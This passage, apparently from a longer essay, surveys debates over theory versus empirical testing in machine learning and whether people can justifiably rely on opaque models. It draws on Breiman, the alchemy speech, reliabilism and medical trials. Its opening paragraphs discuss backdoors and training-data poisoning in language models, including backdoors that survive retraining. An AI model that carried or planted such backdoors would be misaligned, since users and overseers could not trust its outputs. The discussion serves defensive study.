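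A user may also be able to remove the danger without detecting the flaw. The company could prove that it trained the model honestly, as agreed, though this is difficult if the bank also depends on the company's expertise. The bank could add random noise to each application, as in randomized smoothing, but it has to know how large the secret changes are. Training the finished model further may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive it.

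Attackers who can only tamper with training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The defender still has to obtain the examples, and an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever appears in ordinary use.

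## The dispute among researchers over whether machine learning needs theory

Neural networks worked well long before anyone could explain why, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Statisticians argued about it in 2001, machine learning researchers in 2017, and both groups again in 2025, this time about language models.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman left a university post and worked as a consultant for 13 years. During that time he built a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions, to predict whether a chemical contained chlorine from measurements of it. He fitted the tree to 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others, where it was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to another statistician, the first question he got was "What's the model for the data?"

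In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Both picture nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as death or survival. Members of the data modelling culture assume a formula for what happens in the box, for example that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights, check that the data don't clearly contradict the formula, and interpret the weights as facts about nature. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function that predicts the output, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

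He objected that the weights describe the formula, and describe nature only if the formula is roughly right. The usual checks are too weak to show whether it is. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a curved relation, standard tests accepted a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme.

His main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. He compared a logistic regression with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. To find which facts the forest's predictions depended on, he shuffled the values of one fact at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose.

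| Method | Error on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression with all 19 facts | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression with the two facts it ranked highest | 22.9% |
| Random forest with all 19 facts | 12.3% |
| Random forest with either of the two facts it ranked highest | 14.3% |

The regression is easier to read, but it would have misled a doctor about which facts predict survival. The two facts it ranked highest predicted worse than assuming that everyone survives. The forest identified two other facts, and either one predicted almost as well as all 19 together. Breiman concluded that the goal of analysis is "not interpretability, but accurate information".

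The two full models differ by only about eight patients, so this is modest evidence. Breiman also thought accuracy generally requires complexity, but a readable additive model by Caruana and colleagues later beat a random forest at predicting pneumonia deaths. *The Two Cultures*, a retrospective written 20 years after the essay, objects that he held statistical models to an "unrealizable standard" by expecting them to represent well-established mechanisms.

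One of the published comments on the essay supports Breiman's way of judging models but not his preference for opaque ones. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac had built a scorecard with 162 weights. Only one was distinguishable from zero by the usual significance test, so textbook advice would have been to remove most of the others. He kept them all because the scorecard predicted well. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. It also beat a shorter scorecard on four test samples, including samples taken one, two and three years later.

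### The replies of Cox and Efron

In his comment on Breiman's essay, the statistician D. R. Cox accepted black-box prediction for tasks such as flood forecasting, where new cases closely resemble old ones. But people often want predictions about conditions that the data don't cover. One of his examples was how many cancers the United States would avoid each year if doctors used X-rays 10% less. No held-out test can settle this, because there are no records from a country that made the change. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and recommended building a model for such cases from scientific knowledge and whatever data exist.

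The subprime loans of 2004 were a case of the kind Cox described, although they looked like an ordinary prediction problem. The loan predictor was a data model, but its formula did not account for how lenders chose borrowers.

Bradley Efron, another statistician, warned in his comment that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less effort into tuning the old ones. He also thought that complicated methods were harder to criticize and that experiments without theory led to "faddish wandering". Breiman answered that he would accept any method with concrete proof that it worked better. He had gone to a neural network conference in 1992 as a sceptic, and the test results had convinced him.

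Efron's warning about tuning still applies. In 2025 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave one of its most prominent slots to its 18th highest-scoring submission, a paper on min-p sampling, a method for choosing each token when a language model writes. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, reports that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on the method. He then discovered that he could make almost any sampling method look like the best one if he didn't control for how much tuning each method got.

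Suppose two methods are equally good, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher who runs the old method once and reports the best of 20 runs of the new one will find the new one ahead by about 1.9 points on average. Preventing this error requires tuning both methods equally, but it doesn't require a theory of why either one works.

### The alchemy speech

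At the 2017 meeting of NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award for an earlier paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly.

*An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) discusses some of the speech's examples. Changing the order in which a computer adds numbers could lead training to a very different solution. Practitioners also adjusted their networks until the standard training algorithms could fit them, so an algorithm that lowered the training error faster could produce a network with a higher test error.

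Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He added that insisting on theory had already done harm. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would converge on a solution, so researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with guarantees, even though the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

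That history is more mixed than LeCun suggested. Breiman, writing during those years, credited theory with a major advance, the support vector machine. This method separates two classes of examples with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest ones, which are called support vectors. If a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, then for N training examples:

expected error on new data ≤ expected number of support vectors / (N − 1)

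With 10,001 examples and an average of 300 support vectors, a theorem limits a support vector machine's expected error to at most 3%. On handwritten digits from postal codes, a support vector machine had a test error of 4.1%, against 5.1% for a neural network designed for those data. Researchers who switched to support vector machines could therefore cite test scores as well as theorems.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that he was asking for more theory. "Math for math's sake won't help," he wrote. He wanted simple experiments and theorems, so that people who were good at building networks could teach others what they knew. Rahimi and Recht likewise said that rigour mainly meant better experiments, of the kind a physicist would run to explain a puzzling system. They called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". In 2018, according to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and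 several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results.

By then the two sides' positions were close. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding, and Rahimi and Recht said they did not want to slow invention. Neither side proposed using only systems backed by theorems.

### Progress and reliance

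LeCun's examples show that engineers can make progress without theory, but not that users are justified in relying on a particular product. A field can progress despite many failures if researchers keep the ideas that work and drop the others, but a hospital that buys one diagnostic system needs that system to work. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* notes that alchemists made useful discoveries too, but those discoveries were a poor reason to take any particular alchemist's medicine.

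The same evidence can be good enough to guide research but too weak to justify relying on a model. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models kept roughly the same ranking, so researchers had been choosing between designs sensibly. But the models' accuracy fell, which would matter to anyone who had counted on the original figures.

A lack of theory doesn't show that reliance on machine learning is unjustified either. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, points out that medicine achieves reliable results with only a partial understanding of how its treatments work. Nguyen argues that testing substitutes for understanding in AI. Developers can improve whatever the tests measure without being able to explain the improvement, which is why AI has advanced faster than the science behind it.

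Relying on tests works only if they measure what people want. Nguyen therefore makes an exception for aligning AI systems with their designers' aims. A developer has to anticipate failures and know what a powerful system will not do, including in conditions unlike its training. Cox made a similar point about predicting the effects of an untried change.

### Does a language model need statistics?

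In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, which he revised in January 2026, the statistician Weijie Su argues that they do, for two reasons. First, the same prompt can produce different answers, so users need to know how much the answers vary. Second, he expects the models to remain opaque, because they are enormous and because many different designs and training algorithms work about equally well, which leaves no single correct design for a theory to explain. Su thinks that people who study language models are in the position of biologists, who usually have to measure a system and look for patterns, rather than physicists, who can often derive its behavior from known laws.

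One of his examples is a scaling law, a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after the first stage of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the constants from models they have already trained, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a larger model before training it. They found the formula by observation rather than deriving it from a theory of how networks learn. Although it describes systems from the culture Breiman preferred, it is a short, readable model of the kind his opponents favoured.

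Opacity is the stronger of Su's two reasons. The loan predictor always gives the same answer to the same application, but a lender still needs statistics to estimate its error rate because the lender doesn't know who will apply. Likewise, researchers could remove the randomness from a language model and still not know how often it is wrong.

Recht had become impatient with demands for more statistics. By 2025 NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, required authors to complete a long checklist. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, complained of its "weird obsession with statistics" and imagined Breiman's amusement at seeing one culture try to stifle the more successful one. He did not mind the 2021 version, which had a single line on whether authors reported error bars, because he thought it worth knowing whether repeated training gives a stable result. He doesn't oppose all theory, either, as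 his work with Raginsky on generalization without probability shows.

In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, Jessica Hullman (2025) recommended Su's paper and asked what was behind Recht's complaint. A commenter replied that error bars cover only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test cases. Systematic errors are usually larger. For example, if someone uses a model with a different programming language, tools and prompts from those in the benchmark, adding more test questions would not make the score more relevant to that person.

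Recht endorsed this reply. He argued that advice based on classical inference, by which he mainly means significance tests and error bars, had repeatedly been bad for machine learning, and that researchers would have built nothing if they had followed it. In his view, the field advanced because researchers shared code and data, so anyone who doubted a result could check it by running the code. The only rule he wants is a stronger norm of authors publishing their code, data and models.

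He is right that systematic errors are often larger. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the share of faulty problems was more than four times the sampling margin for the best scores. Cox made a similar point in 2001, writing that confidence intervals are "often lower bounds to real uncertainty". But a lower bound is still useful, because if two models' scores differ by less than the sampling margin, readers have reason to doubt that one model is better before they consider any other source of error.

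Hullman was mainly worried about exaggerated claims, in which authors compare their method with a few others and conclude that it is better in general. She didn't defend significance tests, and she warned that statistics can give a false appearance of rigour. She also accepted that selective results come to light more readily in machine learning than in social science, because later researchers try to repeat the work. But she asked what would keep authors' claims in line with the evidence if they didn't have to report how uncertain their results were.

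The min-p paper shows how late correction can come when the field relies on later researchers to find mistakes. A researcher found the problem by experimenting, but this took him three months, and the conference had already honoured the paper. Error bars alone would not have solved the problem, because uneven tuning is a systematic error. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, because reviewers sometimes accept and even highlight flawed studies.

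### "Benefit from" and "need"

In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, Gelman (2025) thought that both sides had overstated reasonable positions. He argued that language models can't strictly need new statistical foundations, because they already exist and are useful, though such foundations might help. He thought Recht had gone from a fair complaint about bureaucracy to calling statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules". Gelman agreed that the NeurIPS checklist was absurd, but said this was evidence only against the checklist.

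A commenter objected that language models had succeeded even though statistics implied that networks with too many parameters shouldn't work. Gelman answered that statisticians had spent decades studying such models and ways to control them. Both had a point, because a VC bound is useless for a large network but doesn't predict that the network will fail.

Su replied in the comments that he had meant "need" literally, because a language model is valid for an application only if it is trustworthy. He argued that deterministic checks can't establish that trustworthiness because the model's output is random, so people have to use statistical guarantees.

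This reply changes the question from whether researchers can make progress to whether users can rely on the result, where the case for statistics is much stronger. But Su's claim about deterministic checks is too broad, because a proof checker can confirm a proof deterministically no matter how randomly a model found it. Su's argument holds only for answers that no program can check, such as most advice.

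### Openness and proprietary models

Recht's remedy works least well for the models that people use most. The companies behind the leading language models keep their parameters and training data secret, so outsiders can't rerun the training or inspect the result. Recht admits this, and he thinks experiments on a closed model reveal something about a product but little about machine learning. According to Su, even developers who publish a model's parameters almost never disclose exactly what data they trained it on.

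Conferences could still refuse papers that don't come with code and data, but this would not help a hospital considering a commercial model. The hospital can only try the model out, and it then needs the kind of statistics that Recht plays down. If a model, commercial or open, makes no mistakes on 20 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

A company can also give selected outsiders partial access, as Anthropic did when it let METR review the internal version of its risk report. Other people can't repeat the review, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

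### Statistics as rules agreed in advance

Recht (2025), in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, argues that statistical tests have a poor record of establishing what is true or what causes what, but are good at regulating what people do. He distinguishes ex ante policy, the rules people agree on before collecting data, from ex post inference, the conclusions they draw from the data afterwards. Theorems can guarantee how a rule will perform, but not that a particular conclusion is right.

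His main example is the approval of new drugs. A regulator and a company agree to assign n patients at random to receive the drug or not. They also agree that the drug passes if

R ≥ t/√n

R is the correlation between receiving the drug and recovering, and t sets how strict the rule is. Recht suggests setting t to 2. Suppose there are 400 patients, half of whom get the drug.

1. The drug needs a correlation of at least 2/√400, or 0.1.
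2. If 120 patients recover with the drug and 100 without it, the correlation is 0.1005, and the drug just passes. With 119 recoveries instead of 120, it would fail.
3. A drug that does nothing has a chance of about 2.3% of passing.
4. American regulators usually expect two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both about once in 2,000 attempts.

The guarantee doesn't show whether the drug that just passed works, or how, but it is still useful to an institution. The regulator knows that few useless drugs will get through, the company knows beforehand what it has to show, and anyone who thinks the standard is too low can propose a stricter one.

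On this view, the NeurIPS checklist is also a rule set in advance, and Recht includes journals' significance tests among such rules. He therefore disagrees with the conference about which rule it should have. He would require open code, data and models instead of the statistical reporting that the checklist requires.

The approach also works for a proprietary model. A hospital and a vendor could agree that the hospital will draw 1,000 new cases at random and buy the vendor's diagnostic system only if it makes at most 38 mistakes. A system with a true error rate of 5% or more would then have less than a 5% chance of passing, however it works internally. The agreement has to cover who marks the answers, whether the vendor must repeat the test after an update, and how many times the vendor can try again. If the vendor submitted 20 versions, each with an error rate of 5% and each tested on new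 cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be more than half.

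## Whether a user must understand a system to be justified in relying on it

A hospital can find out how often a diagnostic system is wrong by testing it on 1,000 random cases, without learning how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether such a test justifies a doctor in believing the system's next diagnosis.

### A thermometer and two views of justification

A mother finds an old thermometer in a drawer, takes her son's temperature, reads 39°C and concludes that he has a fever. The thermometer is accurate, but she has no idea whether it is. Externalists hold that her belief is justified, because her method usually leads to true beliefs. Internalists hold that it is not, because she has no access to any reason for thinking the reading is right. Now suppose she had used a new thermometer with a laboratory certificate but, unknown to her, it had been damaged in the post and read two degrees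 too high. Internalists would count her belief as justified, and externalists would not.

The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, since they use it widely without being able to see the reasons for its outputs.

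Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies the distinction to algorithms. People who demand transparency look for a justification inside the algorithm, in how it got from its input to its output, while reliabilists look for evidence outside it, such as test results and the competence of its builders.

However, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) points out that "internal" can mean either accessible to the user or concerned with the mechanism. The mother could get a reason to believe the reading by studying how the thermometer works or by comparing it with three others. Both would give her access to a reason, but only the first concerns the mechanism. Internalism therefore requires transparency only if the user's reasons have to be about the mechanism. An internalist who accepts test results as reasons can accept an opaque system.

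Schmidt and Blatt also argue that externalism alone can't guide decisions, because people can judge whether a system is reliable only from the evidence they have. In practice, then, the dispute is about whether tests and track records are enough evidence, or whether somebody also has to understand the system.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán's own theory is computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that tends to give true outputs most of the time. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people have to judge it by indicators. Durán compares this to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what they report. He groups the indicators for algorithms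 into three types:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, careful handling of data, and a record of success for the methods used. The software of the Therac-25, a machine for radiation treatment, did badly on this count. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, and it gave patients overdoses.
- **Scientific practice** covers whether the algorithm's concepts fit established knowledge and whether people with the relevant expertise helped to build it.
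- **Social construction of reliability** is Durán's name for what happens when other people debate, test and try to replicate the results.

Durán's main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could expose some patients to other viruses, such as herpes. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their proposal. This is an easy case for Durán because people could test the drug without relying on the system. Even critics of opaque models accept using them to generate ideas that people then check by other means.

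A harder case is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to recognize criminals from ID photographs. They used about 1,850 photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954, which means the network gave a randomly chosen convicted or wanted person a higher score than a randomly chosen unconvicted one about 95% of the time. Durán argues that this result doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connects faces to any accepted theory of crime.

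His verdict is right, but a reliabilist can reach it from error rates alone. Suppose the network classifies 90% of each group correctly. About 85% of the photographs it labels "criminal" in the collection would then show someone convicted or wanted. In a town where one person in 100 has a conviction, only about 8% of the people it labels "criminal" would have one. Being wrong about the other 92% would make the process unreliable, even with a high AUC.

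### Reliable for whom, and who can tell?

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated this success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best.

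Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that this problem also arises within one hospital. Suppose a system and a doctor disagree about an 85-year-old patient. Reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. Overall, the system is right 92% of the time and the doctor 90%, but for patients over 80 the system is right 84% of the time and the doctor 88%. The second comparison seems more relevant. But the patient also has kidney disease, and a third comparison that accounts for this might favor the system again. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons over all the others.

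Narrower groups also contain fewer test cases. If the figures for patients over 80 come from 150 cases, each has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, which is more than the difference between them. An explanation could help here by showing the doctor that the system had ignored the patient's kidney disease. She would then have a reason to follow her own judgement, even though the available error rates gave her none.

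The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection: one terrible mistake can be a reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. For example, a face-matching program might place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused software that worked well on Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the software allowed.

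The missing check explains the failure, but the engineers needed to know beforehand that it was missing. Durán admits in *Beyond transparency* that he has no complete account of how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required reliability also depends on the stakes. A vague memory that the bank opens on Saturdays is good enough if a late deposit means a small fine, but not if it means disaster.

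The same output can mislead one user but not another, depending on what they know about the system. Schmidt and Blatt describe a robot for exploring places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may show "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map designed for radiation from solid objects, so it could mislead an officer in a contaminated laboratory who doesn't know this.

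Most users can't investigate these limits themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the developers' design choices and the problems they expect. They take the reason from Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*: without some information about the inner workings, nobody can tell where errors are likely to come from. Reliabilists therefore also have a use for transparency, but the user doesn't have to be the one who inspects the system.

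### Relying on a system that changes

Updates make it harder to know when to rely on a system. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and medical history before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. He uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to find out why the output changed.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 93% by correcting five answers in every 100 and introducing two new errors. A new test would show that the system had improved. But a doctor who had learned when to trust the old version wouldn't know where the new errors were. Hatherley cites research in which people and a system together performed much worse after an update, and recovered only as the people relearned how the system behaved.

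Ordinary explanation methods describe only the current version of a model, so they don't show users which answers an update will change. Developers can choose updates that change as few answers as possible and tell users which kinds of cases are affected. They can do this without anyone understanding the whole model, but they need more than a new accuracy figure.

### The engineers' argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe engineers' traditional view that the developers and assessors of a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. They cannot understand a neural network this well, because nobody can analyse its millions of weights in the same way. Testing cannot make up for this, since tests cover only a fraction of the situations the system may meet.

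The argument that justified reliance requires understanding is strong where failures must be extremely rare. No feasible test can show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, so engineers have traditionally got most of their confidence from understanding the design. The argument is much weaker for a system that is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, because a test of ordinary size can show whether it meets that limit.

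Bloomfield and Rushby recommend supplementing learned systems in cars with a simple guard that people do understand. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how vehicles move. Engineers can give strong assurance for it under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

A guard this simple can intervene unnecessarily. A self-driving car may correctly recognize a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, perhaps causing a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a third system in between, which would change lanes earlier as a precaution. This system can be learned, because it only has to reduce how often the emergency brake is needed.

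With a guard, people have to understand a small system instead of a large one. This works for cars because engineers can say what a collision is. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the developers of a language model don't know where people will use it, so they can't list the specific hazards. That remains a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that language models have no model of the world, and so are "completely unpredictable". That claim is much less convincing now, and the step from Dallas to Texas that researchers traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against it.

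### Knowing what a model assumes

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) argues that nobody can assess a model's reliability without knowing its assumptions. This doesn't require following every step. Scientists rely on computer simulations with millions of operations that no one could repeat by hand, but they know the few equations that determine the result and know that details such as the computer's choice of random numbers don't matter. Scorzato estimates that the assumptions of a typical scientific model, including the background science, take between 100 and 10,000 characters to write down.

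Nobody has found a short set of rules that determines the outcome of a large neural network regardless of its starting weights and training details. Scorzato concludes that the list of assumptions has to include all those details, which can mean billions of numbers. It is also hard to say where the network applies. A lender can restrict a regression to applicants whose credit scores fall within the range of the data it was fitted to, but the user of an image classifier often can't state a similar limit because nobody knows which features of the image it uses.

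Scorzato also denies that success on a test is enough. If a crazy new theory correctly predicted the result of a national lottery, he writes, we would not feel compelled to accept it. He thinks assuming that the data won't change is useless unless we also assume something about how they are distributed.

That last claim is too strong. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution, so a random sample of the cases in which people will use a model gives a limit on its error rate without assumptions about how the model works. The lottery example also involves only a single success. If the theory correctly predicted the winning numbers every week for a year, people would be foolish to ignore its next prediction, even if they rejected its explanation.

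Scorzato's argument is much stronger when the new cases come from a different source. Someone then has to judge which differences matter, and that depends on what the model uses. A doctor who knows that an X-ray network relies on the markers at the edge of the image can expect trouble at a hospital with different markers. But knowing what a model contains may not reveal the assumption that fails. Anyone could read all fourteen coefficients of the subprime loan predictor without learning that it depended on lenders continuing to check whether borrowers' jobs were secure.

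### Who takes responsibility?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from how scientists depend on each other. No member of a large research team can check everything, so each has to trust the others to be honest and careful. Only someone who can answer for their actions can be trusted in this sense. Instruments have fitted into this account because somebody understood them and could be trusted, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers rather than the bridge itself.

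Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain, because nobody can take full responsibility for a system if even its developers cannot know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. She gives the example of a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. The classifiers reported a toaster when the patch was in view, whatever else was in the picture, and the reason is still not entirely clear. She also worries about choices that involve values, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cases. A scientist who uses an opaque system may have no one to ask whether such a choice was acceptable.

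Peters (2024) replies to Koskinen in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that responsibility has never required full understanding. Parents are usually liable for damage done by a three-year-old, although nobody fully understands why the child acts that way. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard they couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters proposes the weaker condition that developers can take responsibility if they can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He adds that requiring full understanding could excuse companies from answering for their products.

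Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask. But Koskinen wants both liability and a reason to expect reliability, and Peters's example of the child shows that there can be one without the other. A parent may have to pay for a broken window, but that gives the neighbours little reason to expect that the child won't break another. A law could likewise make a company liable for a chatbot's mistakes without giving users evidence that its answers are right. The weaker condition also requires that developers be able to make the system reliable, and whether they can is in dispute when failures must be rare or conditions are new. Peters also accepts that the outside checks on AI may not yet match those on scientists.

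### Is running the model enough?

Shen goes further than Peters and denies that anyone needs to look inside. He distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists |
| 1 | Run it to a limited extent |
| 2 | Run it at will, on any input |
| 3 | Run it at will and see how it works |

Shen claims that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating whether to trust a model. He argues that trusting a tool means expecting specific behaviour from it, such as correct diagnoses for 95% of a hospital's patients. Anyone who can run the model on suitable cases can measure that behaviour. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device.

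But someone who can run a model at will may still lack suitable test cases, as the hospital lacks data on next year's patients. Shen accepts that users must then infer how the model will behave, and that examining its internals can help. In one of his examples, an analysis finds that an image classifier recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon. A user can infer that it will probably miss sauce without a spoon, even before anyone has collected pictures to test this.

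Running a model can't show that it will never fail, because someone may have planted a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable.

Shen claims that running a model is necessary, but he accepts exceptions for simple models and simple expectations. For example, a reader can check the loan predictor's coefficients to see how it treats credit scores. For anything more complicated, he compares relying on inspection alone to approving a drug on theoretical grounds without a trial.

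### Human experts and mysterious drugs

Defenders of opaque systems often accuse their critics of a double standard. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that people demand more transparency from automated decisions than any human decision-maker could provide. A judge can't observe the processes in her own brain, and she may have thought of the reasons she gives only after deciding.

Koskinen answers that in science a claim's justification doesn't depend on how someone arrived at it. A chemist who gets an idea in a dream still has to publish evidence that others can examine. Peters objects that scientists' stated reasons are often rationalizations, and that explanation methods can supply rationalizations for an opaque model too.

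An explanation of a conclusion may describe what caused it or argue that it is correct. A chemist's published argument can be good even if it played no part in her thinking, because readers can check the argument itself. An explanation method usually reports which parts of a medical image influenced a network, and even an accurate report of this kind is not an argument that the patient is ill. A language model can write an argument for its answer, and a reader who can judge that argument can rely on it instead of on the model, much as mathematicians can rely on a checked proof from an opaque source.

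Human errors are also more familiar. Historians know how memory fails, so they question recollections, and scientists have developed methods for catching common human mistakes. Hatherley adds that experts can explain why their advice has changed. Chatbots can now answer questions about their advice too, but their answers may not describe how they produced it. Hatherley also says that new knowledge seldom changes experts' judgement as erratically as an update can change a model's, and that each expert affects fewer people. A model used in 1,000 hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them.

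Familiar errors are easier to catch, but they aren't necessarily rarer. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, simple formulas predicted at least as well as experts. If a fair test on a hospital's own patients shows that a model makes half as many serious mistakes as the hospital's doctors, the hospital would harm patients by refusing to use the model until someone understands it.

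The comparison with drugs comes from the philosopher Alex London. In 2019 he described medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", since doctors often know that a drug helps without knowing how. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, argue that the similarities between drugs and opaque models don't imply that the models can be trusted as drugs can. Medicine instead offers a way of testing that has managed the risks of ignorance before and may do so again.

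A hospital could run a controlled trial of a diagnostic model, as companies do for drugs, by randomly choosing which patients' doctors see its advice. The trial would measure what happens to patients when doctors use the model, which a test on held-out data doesn't. With enough patients, it could have exposed the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although some patients might have been harmed before anyone noticed.

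Drugs are easier to test, however, because they are fixed substances given at a stated dose for a named condition. A model may change with each update, and it may have learned a shortcut that works only where the trial took place. Ratti and Zuchowski also discuss a model that recognizes Covid-19 by symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates and those symptoms become less common, the model gets worse, and people can't anticipate this if they don't know which symptoms it uses. Drugs can also lose effectiveness, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and doctors keep watching for this after a drug is approved.

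The analogy therefore supports relying on an opaque model if its developers keep the version fixed, a trial has tested it for one medical use, and someone monitors the results. It gives far less support to a patient who asks a general chatbot about whatever symptoms they have, because no trial has tested that use as a whole.
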